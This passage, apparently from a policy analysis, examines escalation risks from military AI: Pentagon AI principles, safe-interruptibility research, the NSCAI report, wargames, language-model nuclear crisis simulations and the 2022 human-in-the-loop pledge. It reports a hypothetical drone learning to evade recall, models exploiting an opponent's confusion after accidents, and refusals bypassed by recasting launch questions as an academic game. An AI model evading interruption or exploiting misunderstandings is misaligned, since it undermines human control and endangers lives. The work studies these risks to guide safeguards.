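The board mentions nuclear command in a footnote to its advice on circuit breakers. In August 2019 two scholars with ties to the Air Force, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed rebuilding American nuclear command around AI, on the model of Perimeter, the Russian "dead hand" system for retaliating after an attack. The board reported that academics and senior defense leaders were seriously skeptical of the idea. General Shanahan and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, had both said publicly that they personally thought the military should not deploy such systems. The board presented these views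 as other people's opinions, and none of its twelve recommendations deals with nuclear command.

### Stopping a system that learns

In explaining "governable", the board assumed that AI systems will fail, sometimes in surprising ways. It advised the department to list the ways a system might fail, design the system so that one failure does not spread, and make it safe to interrupt.

Its examples of failure include attack or manipulation by an enemy, influences the designers did not model, a system's ability to modify itself, and mistakes that arise when people and machines work together. The list covers loss of control both to outsiders and to the system itself. The board also wanted systems to detect when they had moved outside the conditions they were built for, at which point they might request guidance from a human operator or halt. Halting is not always safe, since a missile defense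 that stops during a real attack leaves its crew exposed. For complex systems, the board recommended "graceful failure", in which a system loses functions gradually.

Making a learning system safe to interrupt is harder than fitting an off switch, because the system can learn from being switched off. In reinforcement learning, a program usually loses points when it is interrupted. Suppose a patrol drone earns points for every minute it watches a harbor, and its operators recall it whenever it flies too near a border. Over many flights it may learn to keep away from the border, which is what the operators want. But it may also learn to stay where the recall signal is weak, because flights there score higher, even though nobody programmed it to disobey.

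The board cited AI safety research on this problem. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed how to remove the incentive by having the program learn as though the interruptions were not part of its environment. A recall then doesn't teach the drone to avoid or seek recalls. Some standard learning methods already have this property, and others need a small change. A 2017 paper by El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues extended the idea to several agents learning at once, which the board thought particularly relevant to military use in the open world.

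These results are valuable, but they cover only what a reinforcement learning program learns from interruptions. They assume that the stop command gets through and that someone knows when to send it. In a flash war, knowing when to stop is the harder part. The board, which recognized some of these limits, called safe interruption "no easy task" for systems that keep learning in use, asked for more research, and recommended the design only "where appropriate".

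Its strictest advice comes at the end of the discussion. It says that operators should understand what could happen if they use a system to its full extent, and that if unintended harmful outcomes are possible, the department "should not use that system". Deciding not to field a weapon is a stronger safeguard than an off switch, because it does not depend on anyone reacting in time. Neither the board's version of the principle nor the Pentagon's includes this rule.

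### Footnote 85 and weapons that nobody can recall

In footnote 85 of the supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board explained why it had not required a complete off switch for every AI system. It acknowledged that AI systems might behave in undesirable ways that conventional systems do not, including rapid clashes between opposing AIs like a flash crash, and it thought the option of disabling them completely was "worth discussing". But the department already had non-AI systems that it could not turn off or call back after a certain point, so "setting a higher bar for AI systems could constrain the Department". The board also wrote that "concerns over AI systems learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable", and said it had framed the principle as it did because of this mixture of considerations.

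The premise about older weapons is correct. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and the United States cannot recall a nuclear ballistic missile after launching it. If the military accepts this in a missile that can destroy a city, banning a small AI weapon for the same defect seems inconsistent.

But people accept an unrecallable missile partly because they know what it will do. A person chooses the target before launch, the missile follows a path that engineers can calculate, and the flight is over within the hour. In Scharre's terms, control comes from being able to predict a system and being able to correct it. Operators can do almost nothing to correct a ballistic missile in flight, but they can predict its behavior well. An AI system that chooses among targets for hours, in surroundings its designers never saw, is much harder to predict. If operators cannot correct it either, they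 have less control over it than over the missile. Applying the same rule to both would therefore leave the AI system less safe, and the board's own pages on surprising failures and inadequate tests support a stricter rule for AI.

However, the stricter rule should depend on how long a weapon acts on its own, how unpredictable it is to its operators, and how much damage it can do, rather than on whether it contains AI. The board itself gave examples of weapons without AI that could find their own targets. Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two American drones of the 1980s, were designed to hunt enemy radars without further human direction, though the Pentagon canceled both before full deployment. By contrast, an AI component that corrects a missile's aim during its last few seconds has little opportunity to do anything unexpected. A requirement that became stricter as those three factors increased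 would cover the dangerous cases and leave most others unaffected.

The constraint would also burden the department less than footnote 85 suggests. An off switch is almost no burden for maintenance software or a personnel database. It is a burden mainly for weapons that operate far away or out of contact, and unwanted clashes involving those weapons are also the hardest to stop.

A stronger argument for the board's caution is that a remote off switch creates a weakness. An enemy who steals the codes or imitates the signal could disarm American weapons during a battle, so a safeguard against losing control to the system could let an unauthorized party take control. Designers can avoid some of this risk with cut-offs that need no signal, such as a timer, a limit on how far the weapon may travel, or a cap on the number of targets. These options are a good reason to include the word "automated"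 in the board's approved text.

The board wrote the principle without an exception for weapons that cannot be recalled, but contradicted it in the explanatory footnote by assuming that the department may want such weapons. The Pentagon's announcement of its own version includes no comparable explanation, so a designer who has only the adopted sentence could conclude either that every AI weapon needs a working way to stop it or that older practice still sets the standard.

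### Research on escalation and a ranking by risk

Two of the Defense Innovation Board's twelve recommendations directly concern these problems. Recommendation 5 asked the Pentagon's policy office and its Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, to invest in research on competition and deterrence in an age of AI. The board's list of subjects included "escalatory dynamics", "effects on strategic stability" and "opportunities for positive-sum commitments between nations", meaning agreements that would leave both sides better off.

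Giving this work to policy offices made sense, because engineers can study how an American system fails, but whether a rival fears a first strike is a question about politics and strategy. The recommendation also presents competition between countries as a possible source of instability, whereas the department's 2018 summary attributed instability to rivals alone. Like the promises in that summary, the recommendation had no deadline or budget.

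Under Recommendation 9, JAIC would sort the department's uses of AI by their ethical, safety and legal risks. The department would adopt mature technology quickly where the risk was low, and apply more precaution and scrutiny where the technology was less mature or the possible damage greater. This graduated approach, which footnote 85 needed, would let the department go ahead at once with a helicopter-maintenance program but wait for more evidence before going ahead with a system that could fire on another country's ships.

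The ranking would have to cover many systems. According to GAO, by February 2026 the department was reporting 378 "use cases", or specific situations in which it uses AI.

Sorting uses one at a time could still miss escalation. A reviewer would probably have given a low risk rating to the patrol drone that set off the battle in the strait, because the danger came from its connection to other systems and from the response it provoked. The board did not name escalation among its three categories of risk, although a reviewer could count it under safety. A useful ranking would have to consider what each system might set off, including the other side's reactions.

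According to Air Force Times, General Shanahan told reporters that JAIC's teams would put the principles into practice by developing purchasing guidance, technological safeguards and "risk mitigation strategies". Klare reported that Shanahan called writing the principles "the easy part" and said the hard part was "understanding where those ethics principles need to be applied".

The adopted principles were still in place in October 2026, when GAO described Responsible AI as the department's approach to implementing them. According to officials cited that month in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), the department's AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow its own guidelines.

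## The 2021 National Security Commission report and the evidence on escalation

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) as an independent body to advise it and the President on competing in AI. Eric Schmidt, who had also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, was its chair, and Robert Work was vice chair. The commission published its final report on March 1, 2021. The report makes a good comparison with Pentagon policy because the commissioners wanted the military to adopt AI at least as fast as the Pentagon's own strategists wanted, yet they gave a chapter to autonomous weapons and the risk of accidental escalation.

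### The case for moving quickly

In its interim report of November 2019, the commission urged the armed forces to adopt AI without letting debates over ethics and human control "paralyze AI development", according to Breaking Defense (2019). NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* said that the United States "must act now to field AI systems" and that the government was not organizing or investing to win the technology competition. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, the chapter on military operations, called for an "AI-ready" Defense Department by 2025 and warned that the forces would be at a disadvantage on the battlefield if they did not change how they operate.

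Critics saw this as a call for an arms race. According to The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, the report reinforced a belief already common among senior officials in both parties that the United States was in a long struggle with China and might lose. The magazine also quoted the commission's forecast that "warfare will pit algorithm against algorithm". If the forecast is right, the conditions for a flash war will become common.

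### How the commission thought AI could widen a war

The commissioners dealt with this danger in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. They warned that unchecked use of AI weapons around the world could cause "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability", and described four ways it could happen:

- Systems fail to perform as their designers intended.
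- AI systems interact on the battlefield in complex ways that nobody has tested.
- People or machines misread signals or actions.
- Faster, more automated warfare leaves less time and room to calm a crisis.

Only the last three items on the list are needed to explain the imagined battle in the strait, since every system there worked as designed. The list is far more explicit than the public summary of the 2018 strategy, in which the department promised only to "consider" emergent effects.

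The commission also thought all four become more likely if success in battle depends on AI, because states may then rush untested systems into service and choose designs that react quickly, which leaves people less time to oversee them. It made this point while discussing rivals. It judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable weapons, and found "little evidence" that competitors had anything as rigorous. Neither Russia nor China had published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09, and Russia had sent poorly performing uncrewed ground vehicles into combat in Syria.

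Those are fair reasons to worry about Russian and Chinese weapons. But rigorous American testing mainly helps with the first item on the list, because it cannot include a rival's secret software. A 2025 deadline also adds to the pressure the commission described.

The commission's view of human control has a similar gap. The commission endorsed the Pentagon's standard of appropriate levels of human judgment and argued that once a person authorizes an attack on a target or group of targets, a weapon can complete the remaining steps by itself. A weapon operating for a long time in a city might need frequent new authorizations, while one underwater or in space, where conditions are predictable and few people live, would need fewer. This approach makes sense for protecting civilians but is less helpful for preventing escalation, because another country's drone may be hard to predict even in an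 empty stretch of sea.

### Five recommendations

NSCAI matched each strategic risk with an action.

| Danger | Recommended action | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| A state lets AI authorize the use of nuclear weapons | Affirm publicly that only humans can do so, and seek the same promise from Russia and China | The United States, then its rivals |
| AI systems escalate a conflict by accident | Discuss crisis stability in existing talks with Russia, and start equivalent talks with China | Departments of State and Defense |
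| Badly designed or misused weapons behave unpredictably | Write international standards for developing, testing and using them | The United States and its allies |
| No state can check whether others keep an agreement on AI weapons | Research ways to verify compliance | Departments of Defense and Energy |
| AI weapons spread without control | Research ways to stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming them | Departments of Defense and Energy |

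The nuclear recommendation was the most specific. The commission wanted the next Nuclear Posture Review to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Existing policy already required the President's explicit authorization, so the statement would not change US policy. It was meant to reduce other countries' fear of a surprise attack directed by AI and make it easier for them to promise the same. The commissioners were unsure whether Russia and China would do so. Public reports indicated that Russia had once installed its "dead hand" system, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that Beijing would make such a commitment.

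Nobody could verify these promises, but the commission thought they could still help. It reasoned that countries have less incentive to build a risky automatic launch system if they are confident that their rivals are not building one. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other, so a public statement that builds trust can matter. The commission compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, which does not quite fit. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise whatever the other side does, so an unenforceable promise changes nothing. In a footnote, the commission acknowledged that some leaders might automate their launch systems anyway because they trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order.

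In another footnote, which limits the promise, the commission said AI *should* help with early warning, launch detection, and combining data from several sensors to check an alarm from one of them. That could help someone in the position of Stanislav Petrov, who had to rely on his own judgment to doubt a single warning system. It would also let AI influence nuclear decisions through advice, which Geist and Lohn had described as one of the routes to disaster. A president could order a launch because of a false warning assembled by AI without breaking the promise.

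For conventional forces, the commission hoped that talks would lead to two measures. One was an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which would set rules of the road for autonomous systems. Such an agreement might have specified how close a drone could come to a warship in the strait. The other was "automated escalation tripwires", built into the systems, which would stop escalation in certain situations until a person intervened. A tripwire in the Northern shore battery would have held its missiles until an officer approved the launch.

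A tripwire slows down the side that installs it, and the other side cannot see that it is there. The commission separately proposed verification research, which might help rivals check for one. It suggested that AI weapons could keep tamper-resistant records of their actions, which international inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation. The records would help establish how a clash began, but only afterward.

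The commission cited permissive action links, devices that prevent people from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization, as a precedent for sharing safety technology. The United States gave the technology to the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The commissioners did not know whether AI had an equivalent that would prevent accidental escalation without also improving a rival's weapons. Permissive action links address only loss of control to unauthorized parties.

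### The argument over a ban

The commission opposed a worldwide ban on AI-enabled and autonomous weapons for several reasons. Countries had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Verifying a ban would require foreign inspectors to examine the code in each country's weapons, which governments were unlikely to allow. Promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mainly constrain the United States and its allies. If the allies joined a ban that the United States rejected, US and allied forces would have more trouble fighting together.

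The commission also made the humanitarian argument that better target recognition could prevent some harm to civilians. It cited a study by Larry Lewis of CNA, which indicated that about half of the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan began with a misidentified target.

Critics in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, replied that the factors the commission blamed for escalation also make autonomous weapons unpredictable for civilians, and that the commission should have examined this in more depth. They pointed out that someone who uses such a weapon does not choose a specific target. The person may therefore not know whom or what it will strike, which is a problem for the commission's view that a single human authorization is enough to preserve accountability.

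The same critics weaken the objection about definitions. They wrote that the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross both generally understand autonomous weapons as those that select and strike targets without human intervention. Diplomats would still have to settle difficult cases, but they could start from this shared understanding.

The commission's best argument against a ban on autonomous weapons is that nobody could verify compliance. However, it had also recommended seeking an unverifiable nuclear promise from the same two governments whose word it distrusted. These positions are compatible only if states have less incentive to break the nuclear promise than to break a ban. A state may see little advantage in letting a computer launch its nuclear weapons but a large one in secretly keeping autonomous drones. The commission did leave room for narrower limits on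 particular technologies once states could verify compliance.

### Which recommendations the government took up

The nuclear recommendation had the clearest result. The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the first since the report, contained a pledge to keep a human in the loop. The commission may not deserve all the credit, since it had asked the department to state an existing policy. The third recommendation, on standards, resembles the Political Declaration of February 2023, though the State Department led that effort and opened it to countries that weren't allies.

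The talks went less well. Washington suspended its strategic dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the first talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments took place only in May 2024. The incidents agreement was still only an idea that spring. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that CNAS, after running a tabletop game with Stanford's Hoover Institution, urged Washington to lead in writing rules to keep American and Chinese uncrewed vessels and aircraft from colliding. Both countries were by then planning to send large numbers of them into the Pacific.

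The two research recommendations are harder for outsiders to track, because work on verifying or locking AI weapons involves designs that the government keeps secret.

### Wargames with human players

The commission based its reasoning about escalation on how the technology works. RAND had already used a game to study escalation, which Yuna Wong and colleagues described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game's scenario, China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used those choices to show resolve.

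According to RAND, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the game's designers had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other while nobody cared. Instead, the fighting killed people, and then "it was a different game". She said the machines escalated in ways the humans did not expect and could not manage. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to back down.

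This was a single exploratory game. The autonomous fleets were imaginary, so their behavior depended on the game designers' assumptions. The game showed that experienced analysts could reach a flash war from plausible starting conditions, but not how often one would happen.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the think tank CSIS, made a similar objection to the whole literature. It argued that claims about AI and escalation rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games, and that nobody had tested them. It also argued that AI might calm a crisis by giving leaders better information. In early 2023, CSIS ran two tabletop exercises as a randomized experiment with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience.

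The players led a fictional country, Green, whose ally had a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple. CSIS divided them at random into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned how advanced Purple's AI was. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.

The two groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference. More than 60 percent of the players in each group combined several kinds of response, and nobody relied on military options alone. CSIS concluded that the result ran against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. In discussion, the group that didn't know about Purple's AI put more effort into diplomacy to clear up the uncertainty.

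The experiment tested whether information about a rival's AI makes experienced people more aggressive, which is a narrower question than the one RAND asked. It did not test what happens when machines act before people can, because the organizers had scripted Purple's moves in advance and the players had time to talk. With 29 players, it could also have missed a moderate effect. Some players did worry that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack, a misreading similar to the one that begins the battle in the strait.

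### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, also let researchers study the question by having the AI itself play. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which eight fictional nations, all controlled by the same model, chose actions from a fixed list over a series of turns. All five models they tested, which are now far out of date, escalated to some degree, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

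*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) followed within months. It compared how 107 national security experts and simulated players run by language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Kenneth Payne of King's College London, the study found the models significantly more aggressive than the people and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

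In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total, including one by each model against a copy of itself.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the 21 games had deadlines built into the scenario.

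At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, a side threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the other's homeland. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) understated the first result by presenting the 95 percent as threats, but the paper also gives that figure for actual use.

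| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both by simulated accident |

No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. Of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up, only a quarter led the opponent to de-escalate.

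The accidents are the part of the study closest to unintended escalation. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with a more severe one. Accidents happened at least once in 86 percent of the games, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about them. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the program turned them into all-out war.

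A leader in a real crisis might urgently explain such an accident. The models could do so in their public statements, but some treated the other side's confusion as an advantage. In one case, Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear signal. The commission's proposal for talks with rivals assumes that both sides want to clear up misunderstandings, but Payne's examples suggest that an AI adviser might recommend exploiting them.

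### Why the models escalated

The rules of the game explain part of the result. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated than its opponent, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that made a concession would therefore usually lose territory. Some scenarios encouraged escalation more strongly. In the one about fear of a first strike, Payne told both models that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action.

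League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found direct evidence in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the rules given to AI players affect whether they escalate. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players could write their own moves and set their own goals, and they avoided war. They avoided it again after the analysts gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

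League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledged that the results were not conclusive. Their game differed from Payne's both in how players made moves and in whether players had assigned goals, so they could not tell which difference kept the first two versions peaceful.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggested a cause in the models' training. Language models learn from published writing, and published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on adversaries believing their threats, and they express their doubts in private, so models cannot learn from them.

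Neither explanation is enough alone, because the results varied widely when Payne ran the same alliance scenario with different models. Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic attack within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. The rules were the same, so differences between the models must have mattered too. Payne suspected that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human feedback, in which people reward a model for answers they consider harmless, but he could not check this from outside OpenAI.

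Wording can also change the outcome. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) describes a game in which only one of two fictional countries has nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal in ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave inside military planning software, where the request may look like a routine exercise.

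League and Dawson proposed separating the causes by keeping one model and one scenario fixed, running the game a few hundred times, and changing only the type of moves and the source of the goals.

### From a game to a real command

These percentages don't measure how likely a real war is. Payne wrote that 21 games were too few for strong statistical confidence in all of the findings, and newer systems have since replaced the models he tested. More runs would measure a model's tendencies more precisely but wouldn't show whether the game resembles a real crisis. League and Dawson compared this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. Researchers would need evidence from outside the model to check it, and no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war.

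Games with human players also have distortions. According to League and Dawson, players are more inclined to act than real leaders are. Players also don't risk death. Payne suggested that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and that models may lack anything like it.

The larger gap is that militaries are not proposing to let a language model decide alone. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He was more concerned about models that already advise human strategists. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that AI's main effect is on how people think about escalation, not on launch decisions. Panda and Reddie objected that games between models show how models behave, while people would still make the decisions in a nuclear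 crisis.

None of the RAND, CSIS or Payne games measured how often experienced officers under time pressure follow bad advice from a current model. RAND's players managed imaginary machines, the CSIS players received information about a rival's machines, and Payne's models had no people to advise. Because of automation bias, officers might follow such advice too readily. But they might instead immediately reject a recommendation to use nuclear weapons, in which case the models' aggression would matter much less.

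Games can still reveal a dangerous tendency before a system enters service. RAND recommended that planners evaluate how escalatory new systems, and new ways of using them, could be. But a narrow test could easily mislead. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one, so a tester who had tried only the scenarios without deadlines would have rated it a cautious adviser. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, so time pressure may not be the whole cause of the difference.

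## The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review: the promise to keep a human in the loop

In October 2022, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was already rebuilding the equipment a President would use to learn of an attack and order a response.

### Where the pledge came from

The Pentagon had not comprehensively updated its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system for almost three decades, according to the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*. Breaking Defense later reported that some of the equipment used floppy disks until 2019, and that staff officers still sometimes typed in information by hand or passed it on over secure telephones.

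In 2018 the department planned to protect its satellites and networks, improve missile warning, and "adapt new technologies for information display and data analysis" to support the President and senior advisers. The modernization plan doesn't mention AI or a human in the loop. But a tool that analyzes data for the President is an obvious way for AI to enter nuclear command, and some of the experts at Geist and Lohn's workshops worried about such tools.

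General Shanahan, then JAIC's director, told a conference at Georgetown University in September 2019 that nuclear command was the "one area where I pause" about adopting AI, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). JAIC had no part in the modernization. Shanahan called nuclear command "the ultimate human decision", which would be a reason for caution however good computers became. He also cited "the immaturity of technology today", an objection that weakens as the technology improves.

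Breaking Defense added that for AI weapons in general, the Pentagon's standard phrase had shifted from a human "in" the loop to a human "on" the loop, partly because waiting for a person's approval would make defense against cyberattacks too slow. Officials kept the stricter phrase for nuclear weapons. In 2016 the Air Force was considering whether its new B-21 bomber should be able to fly without a crew. General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said of nuclear missions, "I like the man in the loop". *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a CNA study for the State Department, cites Rand and Shanahan as evidence of a cautious American approach.

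Two allied statements came out shortly before the American pledge. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives the wording of all three.

| Date | Issuer | What the issuer promised to maintain | Names AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Yes |
| August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom and France | "human control and involvement" for actions critical to "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | No |
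| October 2022 | United States | a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the President's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment" | No |

The American pledge closely follows the three-power statement, which the governments submitted to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The main change is that "human control and involvement" became a human "in the loop". A person can be in the loop without having much control, so the three-power wording was arguably stronger. Although the three-power statement was published first, officials may have written the American pledge before it, since the Pentagon had sent Congress a classified version of the review in March 2022. The Pentagon held back the public version until October 27, probably because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, an analysis by the Federation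 of American Scientists.

The pledge drew little attention at first. It does not appear in the FAS analysis, the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), or the Arms Control Association's first response, *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals* (Kimball, 2022). FAS and the Arms Control Association were more concerned that President Biden had not ruled out using nuclear weapons first.

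### Reading the sentence phrase by phrase

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) ends its list of safeguards against "unintended nuclear escalation" with the promise to keep a human in the loop. The department wrote that such escalation can result from accidental or unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The other safeguards include several layers of control over launches, overlapping sensors, and forces that can survive a first attack and still respond. The department was writing about accidents in general, and the review never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

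Because the pledge does not name a technology, it covers ordinary software, systems that learn, and anything invented later, and nobody can escape it by arguing about what counts as AI. But the omission also gives an official buying software for a warning center no particular reason to check it for the weaknesses of AI.

The pledge applies "in all cases", with no exception for a surprise attack or the death of the country's leaders, so it rules out an American "dead hand". Lawfare's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023) called the commitment a valuable first step but warned that it depended on circumstances. The US military felt no need for AI-enabled nuclear weapons, in part because it did not see other nuclear powers building them. The policy has remained in place through one change of President so far, and the Trump administration restated it in May 2026.

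"A human" could be the President or a junior officer. The department set no standard for this person's training, information or time to think. It put "in the loop" in quotation marks but did not define it. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon adopted a definition in 2012 for weapons that need a human operator to select and authorize specific targets. That definition fits firing a missile but not reading a radar screen, because a warning officer does not choose targets. It is therefore unclear whether an officer would count as "in the loop" or only "on the loop" if they could stop a false warning but the system did not need their approval.

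The promise covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions. Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, wrote that the command and control system must give the President accurate information, connect the President with advisers, and carry decisions to the forces. "Informing" seems to cover the first two tasks and "executing" the last. The promise is therefore much broader than the NSCAI recommendation, which dealt only with who authorizes a launch.

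The word "critical" narrows the promise by an unknown amount, because the department did not explain how to tell a critical action from any other. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) reports that, by some estimates, nuclear command depends on more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The public text does not assign anyone to decide which of these systems do critical work.

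In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, Lin (2025) asked whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early warning. He described a chain with no people in it that runs from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the national leader. In his view, this would technically satisfy the nuclear powers' promises, because the leader is human.

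The American wording makes that reading harder to defend than Lin allowed. The department promised a human for "all actions" critical to informing the President, and a judgment that missiles are on their way is among the most important information a President could receive. But an official who wanted to automate the assessment could argue that the President's own review of the result puts a human in the loop, and the Nuclear Posture Review does not settle the argument.

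The pledge protects decisions "by the President", who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. After an attack, it might be unclear who the President is. McDonnell and colleagues imagined an AI system that gives launch authority to the highest-ranking survivor who can still communicate with the forces. If that system made a mistake, the wrong person could give an order, even if a human took part in every later step.

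The pledge also covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so people will be involved in stopping as well as starting. Ending a nuclear war may be as hard as avoiding one, since orders to stop have to reach forces whose communications are damaged. An automatic cut-off that halted a strike might conflict with the pledge, even though such a cut-off would be most useful after a launch based on a false alarm.

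### An illustration: a false alarm moves up the chain

The following illustration uses time limits from McDonnell and colleagues but does not describe actual American procedure. If Russia or China launched intercontinental missiles, American leaders would have roughly 30 minutes to choose and carry out a response before the first warheads exploded. Carrying out launch orders would take 5 to 15 of those minutes, leaving 15 to 25 for everything else.

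Suppose a technician accidentally loads realistic test data into the live computers of a warning center at 3:00 a.m. Nobody has launched anything.

- **3:00, sensor data.** The computers receive what looks like a satellite's detection of heat from rocket engines.
- **3:01, classification.** AI software compares the signals with past launches and with radar data, which come from the same test file. It labels them an attack by 40 missiles and gives its confidence as 97 percent.
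- **3:03, analyst.** A duty officer has two minutes to accept or reject the label. Every screen in the room agrees with it.
- **3:06, conference.** The officer has accepted it. Commanders and advisers join a call with the President, and software shows them three possible responses, ranked from best to worst.
- **3:14, President.** An aide warns that if the President wants to launch before the warheads land, the order may have to go out within a minute.
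- **3:15, launch crew.** If the President orders a launch, crews will receive the order, check that it is genuine and fire.

| Step | Plainly forbidden | Plainly allowed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A signal that triggers a launch by itself | Automatic detection of heat or radar echoes | Software that discards a signal before anyone sees it |
| Classification | Software that turns the label "attack" straight into a launch order | A provisional label for a person to check | A label that goes to the President without a person checking it |
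| Analyst | Nothing, because a person is already present | An officer who uses AI to compare sensors | An officer who sees only the AI's own output, or who can stop a warning but need not approve it |
| Conference | Software that picks a response and sends the order | Charts and summaries made by AI | Software that drops options before anyone sees them |
| President | A computer that decides, or that orders a launch if the President does not answer | A President who follows an AI recommendation | A President whose only information comes from AI |
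| Launch crew | A missile that fires without a person acting on the order | Electronic transmission of the order | Software that alone decides whether the order is genuine |

Every case in the "forbidden" column is a launch without a human decision or a human act. The unclear cases are mostly about what the people in the chain know and whether they can check it. In the example, the officer, the commanders and the advisers all fail to catch the false alarm without breaking the pledge, and the President could start a nuclear war without breaking it either.

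A telephone call to a radar station could have exposed the mistake, because the crew there would have seen an empty screen. The pledge does not require such a call. A requirement to confirm every attack warning with a source outside the central computers would protect the President better than adding another officer to look at the same display.

The pledge is also hard to apply after launch. No human steers a ballistic missile in flight, although guiding it to its target is surely critical to executing the President's decision. The department must therefore have meant "actions" to end at some point, probably at launch. It is unclear whether the pledge covers a nuclear cruise missile that uses AI to plan its own route around enemy defenses, a case that McDonnell and colleagues considered as a possible cause of a failed mission.

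### What a human presence does not fix

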